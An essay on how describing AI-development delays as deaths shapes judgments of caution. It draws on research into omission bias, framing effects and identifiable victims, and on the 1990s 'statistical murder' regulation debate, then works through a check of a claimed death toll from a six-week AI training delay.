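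Describing deaths from delay as a "cost" treats faster development as the default. If we start from today's death rate instead, earlier cures are a benefit of speed and an AI catastrophe is a harm of it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but insisting on one can make it seem that only the other side has anything to justify.

Barnett's presumption of liberty puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop a developer. That is a bad rule for a system that could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators have certified it, even though those passengers choose to fly.

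Under a deadline like the FDA's old one, the developer would have to wait for a fixed period, and the agency would then have to find a specific danger or allow the release. This would protect patients from an agency that never decides. But the testers of GPT-6 Astra couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and under such a deadline their uncertainty would have counted in favour of release. For systems that might kill everyone, it seems better to extend the wait when tests are inconclusive, as long as the agency has to publish an estimate of the deaths each extension may cause.

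## How does talk of deaths change the way people judge caution?

An agency could publish the same estimate by writing that a longer wait "will kill 500,000 people", that it "allows 500,000 deaths from disease", or that ending the wait "would save 500,000 people". Psychologists have studied such differences in wording for more than forty years, and they usually find that wording affects people's judgments, though less than the early experiments suggested.

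### A vaccine that kills some children

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely but kills some children. The students had to give the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Anyone who wanted as few children as possible to die would have said 9 in 10,000, but only 9 per cent of the students gave an answer that high. Most chose a number between 1 and 8, and 23 per cent would accept no deaths from the vaccine.

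They were much more tolerant if the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. In that case, 47 per cent accepted 9 deaths. Many had objected because the vaccine could kill a child who would otherwise have lived.

Ritov and Baron call this pattern *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer harm that comes from not acting, even when acting would do less harm. They consider it a mistake because, if nobody can tell which children are vulnerable, every child is safer with the vaccine and so has reason to want it. Some students partly agreed. One wrote that they would feel "more responsible for his death" if a child died from the vaccine rather than the flu, and added that this sounded strange.

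An accelerationist could say that AI is like the vaccine, and that people who allow 62 million deaths a year to continue because AI might kill a smaller number are making the students' mistake. That is right if AI is the less dangerous option. But the students knew both death rates exactly, whereas the two sides in the AI debate disagree about how many people AI would kill. People who refuse a vaccine because they think it is deadlier than the disease aren't showing omission bias, even if they are wrong.

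In another experiment, which bears on AI more directly, Ritov and Baron told students that only 100 in every 10,000 children were vulnerable to the vaccine, and that no available test could identify them. The overall risk stayed the same, but 12 students became less willing to vaccinate and only 2 became more willing. Similar information about who was vulnerable to the flu made no consistent difference. People seem to worry more about missing information on the effects of acting than on the effects of leaving things alone.

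When testers report that they can't tell whether an AI model is safe, people notice the missing information. Nobody publishes a report saying that we can't tell which patients will die without the model, and this difference could make people too cautious. But a pause may give the testers time to find the missing information, which the students had no way of getting.

### Harm by saying nothing

To study blame, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 students about John, a club tennis player about to face a famous professional in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the salad dressing contains it. In one ending, he recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it himself, and John keeps quiet because he wants to win. In both, the opponent spends the night with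 a stomach ache.

About two-thirds of the students thought John's silence was less immoral than his recommendation, and only one thought the opposite. Most of those who explained the difference said he did less to cause the stomach ache by keeping quiet. In later experiments, people often excused an actor if the same thing would have happened if he had not been there.

The researchers also asked 48 people about an infection with a 20 per cent chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15 per cent chance of causing brain damage itself. In 13 per cent of the comparisons, people rated doing nothing as the better choice. When the treatment had the 20 per cent risk and the infection the 15 per cent risk, people preferred the treatment in 2 per cent of comparisons. So only a few people would accept a greater risk to avoid acting.

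Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis story and one about a witness to a car accident with 313 Americans online. Each person read only one ending of each story, whereas Spranca and colleagues had shown each student all the endings, which may have prompted comparisons. People still judged the active wrongdoer more harshly, by a little under half a standard deviation. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the active version would give the harsher rating about 63 per cent of the time.

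But those readers also thought the active wrongdoer intended the harm more. Part of the difference may come from a sensible guess about motives, since people who stay silent are often just shy or confused. The original students had less reason to guess, because they could compare the endings and see that John wanted the same thing in each.

A later review, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), combined 21 samples and found an average effect of about the same size. The estimate was imprecise, and the effect was larger for blame than for decisions. That fits an older paper, *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, in which Connolly and Reb doubted that the vaccine studies showed a general bias towards inaction. The evidence that people blame others more for acting than for not acting is stronger than the evidence that they would let more people die to avoid acting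 themselves.

### Is it a mistake?

The experiments can't settle whether the pattern is a bias, because calling it one assumes that acting and not acting are morally equal when intentions and knowledge are the same. Spranca and colleagues argue for that view, but someone who agrees with Philippa Foot would say that the students had recognized a real moral difference. The researchers accept that people might make better moral judgments overall by sticking to the distinction, although they doubt it.

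Many of the students seem to have meant what they said. They saw the endings side by side, had as much time as they wanted and wrote down their reasons. People usually correct a slip under those conditions. But it is hard to find a moral reason for a patient to choose a 20 per cent risk of brain damage for herself over a 15 per cent risk. Nobody else is involved, so she can't be protecting anyone's rights, and she is probably making a mistake.

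A pause in AI falls somewhere between these cases. Ritov and Baron's argument works when everyone faces both dangers equally, because then everyone prefers the smaller one. But disease threatens the old far more than the young, so a healthy 20-year-old could reasonably object to a launch that lowers the average risk of death while raising hers.

It is also unclear which side is acting, since training a model and passing a law against it are both actions. Andreessen's phrase "prevented from existing" presents the pause as the action, while a supporter of the pause would say that people are merely choosing not to build something dangerous. If the experiments' results apply here, people will blame the pause more under his description than under the supporter's, for the same number of deaths.

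That could change what officials do as well as what the public thinks of them. *The omission strategy* argues that people's preference for harming by omission can be explained by how others will judge them. For example, most people think it worse to poison a man than to withhold the antidote, so someone who wants to avoid blame has a reason to prefer withholding it. Calling delay "murder" increases the blame for withholding. This might usefully correct an agency that was too slow because nobody noticed the patients it failed, but it might also frighten a careful official into releasing a model she should have held back.

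### 200 saved or 400 dead

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the first response, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Of these students, 22 per cent chose the certain option.

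People seem to avoid gambles when they think about saving lives, but to accept them more readily when they think about losing lives. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half the original size. Researchers still disagree about the cause. David Mandel argued that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two descriptions aren't equivalent, and he found that the effect disappeared when the options included the word "exactly". Christina Chick and colleagues later found that the effect remained after similar clarifications.

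For moral questions, the effect of wording looks small. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) combined 146 experiments with almost 50,000 participants. The average difference between positive and negative wordings was half a standard deviation, but it fell to about a fifth of a standard deviation after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results.

Launching superintelligence is a gamble, while waiting means certain deaths from disease. Tversky and Kahneman's result suggests that people who have just heard that 170,000 people die every day will be readier to take the gamble. That gives accelerationists a reason to start with the daily death toll. (We shouldn't assume that the effect is as strong when the worst outcome is extinction as when it is 600 deaths.)

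One way to make readers less likely to be swayed by framing is to describe the same outcome in terms of both deaths and survival. If AI would otherwise prevent a tenth of deaths, then in a year without it, 62 million people would die instead of 55.8 million. Equivalently, 99.24 per cent of people would survive the year instead of 99.32 per cent. The difference seems huge in the first description and negligible in the second.

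### One girl or thousands of patients

Almost all the lives at stake in this debate are statistical lives, meaning that we expect some deaths in a population but don't know who will die. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that strangers will send many small donations if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation, but that few will give money if they read in a report that hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax and slightly more people will die as a result.

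In a similar 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for people who read statistics about hunger in Africa. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have reduced their sympathy for Rokia. But Maximilian Maier and colleagues recently repeated the main comparison with about 1,000 people and found no difference. A 2016 review of earlier studies had found only a very small average effect.

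A named victim might move people more because she is easier to picture, because she is certain to die without help, or because she is the whole group at risk. In 1997 Karen Jenni and Loewenstein tested explanations like these and found clear support only for the last, that people care more about deaths that make up a large share of the group at risk. If they are right, deaths from a pause will seem unimportant to most people, because a one-year delay would lead to only about one extra death for every 1,300 people alive. A catastrophe that killed everyone should seem much worse, at least to people who believe it could happen.

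Accelerationists have an advantage because some of the victims they point to are alive and can speak. A woman with motor neurone disease can tell Congress that she needs a cure within three years, and Amodei can write about his father. Nobody can introduce a victim of a future catastrophe. After a smaller accident, the advantage would shift to the other side, because reporters could name the people an AI system had killed but not those it would have saved. Either kind of story can draw attention to a danger that people had ignored, but it is very little evidence of how many others are in the same position.

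### Do warnings about AI change minds?

In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had a total of 10,800 people read news headlines about AI. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, some described harms AI was already causing, and others described its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe. They didn't reduce worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation, though critics of such warnings had feared they would. Whichever headlines they read, people were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

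This is good evidence that a headline can shift concern, but people can be worried without supporting a pause. A headline about benefits is also much milder than accusing regulators of murder. Support for the same six-month pause differed by about nine percentage points between YouGov's question, which mentioned "profound risks", and Rethink Priorities' more neutral one. A message about patients dying might reduce support by as much. A fair test would give some people the number of deaths alone and others the same number beside an estimate of the deaths a pause might prevent.

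### "Statistical murder"

American politicians and officials have argued for decades about whether regulation kills people. Critics accused the FDA of causing deaths by delaying drugs. In the early 1990s, critics extended the argument to rules that didn't delay treatment, saying that costly rules make people poorer and that poorer people die younger.

In *UAW v. OSHA* (1991), a federal appeals court considered a rule that required factories to lock dangerous machines during repairs. Judge Stephen Williams wrote separately that a safety rule could kill more workers than it saved if it reduced their incomes enough. He cited an estimate by the analyst Ralph Keeney that each $7.5 million of regulatory costs might lead to one death.

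The following March, the White House budget office used this figure against a proposed limit on hazardous chemicals in workplace air. The rule would cost $163 million a year and save 8 to 13 lives. Dividing the cost by $7.5 million gives about 22 deaths, so the office suspended its review and asked whether the rule would do more harm than good. After complaints in Congress, the office resumed the review within weeks.

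Poverty shortens lives, but the calculation was weak. Poor people die younger partly because illness stops them from working, so changing their incomes may affect their death rates less than the raw comparison suggests. The effect also depends on who loses the money, since a wealthy shareholder is unlikely to die as a result of losing $1,000. And factories spend the $163 million on things like ventilation, which other workers are paid to make, so the money isn't lost. Converting the economic growth lost during an AI pause into deaths raises the same problems.

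A larger number soon replaced this one. Tammy Tengs and John Graham of Harvard looked at 185 ways of saving lives, from cancer screening to pollution controls. They estimated that the United States could save 60,200 more people a year, without spending more, by moving money to the measures that saved the most lives per dollar. In testimony to Congress in 1995, Graham called the existing spending pattern "statistical murder". He was supporting Republican bills to make agencies weigh costs against benefits more strictly. The bills later stalled in the Senate.

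The estimate soon turned into a claim that regulation killed 60,000 Americans a year. Even opponents repeated this claim. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said the study concluded that over 60,000 people die each year because of "irrational government regulation".

The research had not concluded this, as the law professor Heinzerling (2002) showed in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. More than half of the possible gain came from medicine, for example doctors doing more to help patients stop smoking. Less than 2 per cent came from rearranging the work of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Tengs herself told the Senate that the research wasn't an analysis of what regulators had done. But Graham had cited it in support of regulatory reform.

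Heinzerling also found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the study had never taken effect. The EPA had rejected some and never proposed others, and a court had overturned its bans on 21 asbestos products. Nobody had proposed the most expensive measure in the pair's earlier work, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Yet Graham described this control as a standard that "imposes" those costs.

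A study of what a country could do may include measures that don't exist, but it is a mistake to move money out of them, since nobody is spending it. Tengs said that the study had treated only 20 of its 185 measures as completely unused, so it must have treated at least 59 environmental measures as partly in use when no rule required them. She explained that experts thought some companies had adopted such measures voluntarily. In her *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* (2002), Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would choose to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and complained that Tengs still hadn't said which measures she meant.

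Heinzerling had opposed Graham's appointment to run the White House office that reviews regulations, so she wasn't a neutral critic. She couldn't calculate how much the mistake had inflated the total, because she never got the underlying figures. A country that spent its health budget better could still save many lives, perhaps tens of thousands a year. Her criticism weakens the accusation of "murder" much more than it weakens that claim, because it shows that the people accused controlled only a small part of the problem.

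She made the same complaint about which spending the study covered. It reallocated money only among programmes that save lives, and did not weigh the value of tobacco subsidies, bombers or riding mowers against the lives that money could have saved. She pointed out that, by the study's own logic, including such spending would have revealed many more statistical murders.

In *The Humbugs of the Anti-Regulatory Movement*, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) set out to discredit the best-known proponents of the view that regulators generally perform badly. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs*, Ackerman later compared talk of ruinous regulation to anti-communism, because he thought both narrowed the range of policies people were willing to discuss. Graham, who had spent five years in the White House, defended his method in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*. He argued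 that weighing costs against benefits had also protected life-saving rules, especially under a pro-business Republican administration. Ackerman and Graham could both be right, since officials can use cost-benefit analysis to defend good rules and politicians can use it to attack all rules at once.

### Checking a number about AI

A post might claim that Anthropic's six-week delay will kill seven million people. That figure would be the number of people who die in any six weeks, about 12 per cent of the 62 million who die each year.

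The post treats a cure for everything as if it were ready to use, much as Tengs and Graham's study treated unused pollution controls as if companies were paying for them. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, the post's figure drops to about 700,000 deaths. The post also assumes that six weeks without training means six weeks without progress. Using Lifland's estimate of two or three days of lost progress lowers the toll further, to between 34,000 and 51,000. That is still terrible, but it is at least 140 times smaller than the post's figure.

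We should also ask whether those blamed for the deaths could have prevented them. The EPA was blamed for deaths that depended mostly on doctors, and an AI company could be blamed when patients die because their hospitals can't afford a drug.

Finally, the post gives only the deaths on one side. People who cited the 60,000 seldom compared it with the deaths that regulation prevents, which can be much more numerous. *Heinzerling calls out misleading cost claims on environmental regulations*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, cites an EPA study that projected the Clean Air Act alone would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020. That figure comes from the agency that enforces the law, and it deserves the same scrutiny as Graham's.

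The deaths attributed to Anthropic's six-week delay have to be weighed against any fall in catastrophe risk. Even if the delay leads to 51,000 deaths, it saves as many people on average if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 160,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so neither Anthropic nor the post can prove whether the delay was worth it.
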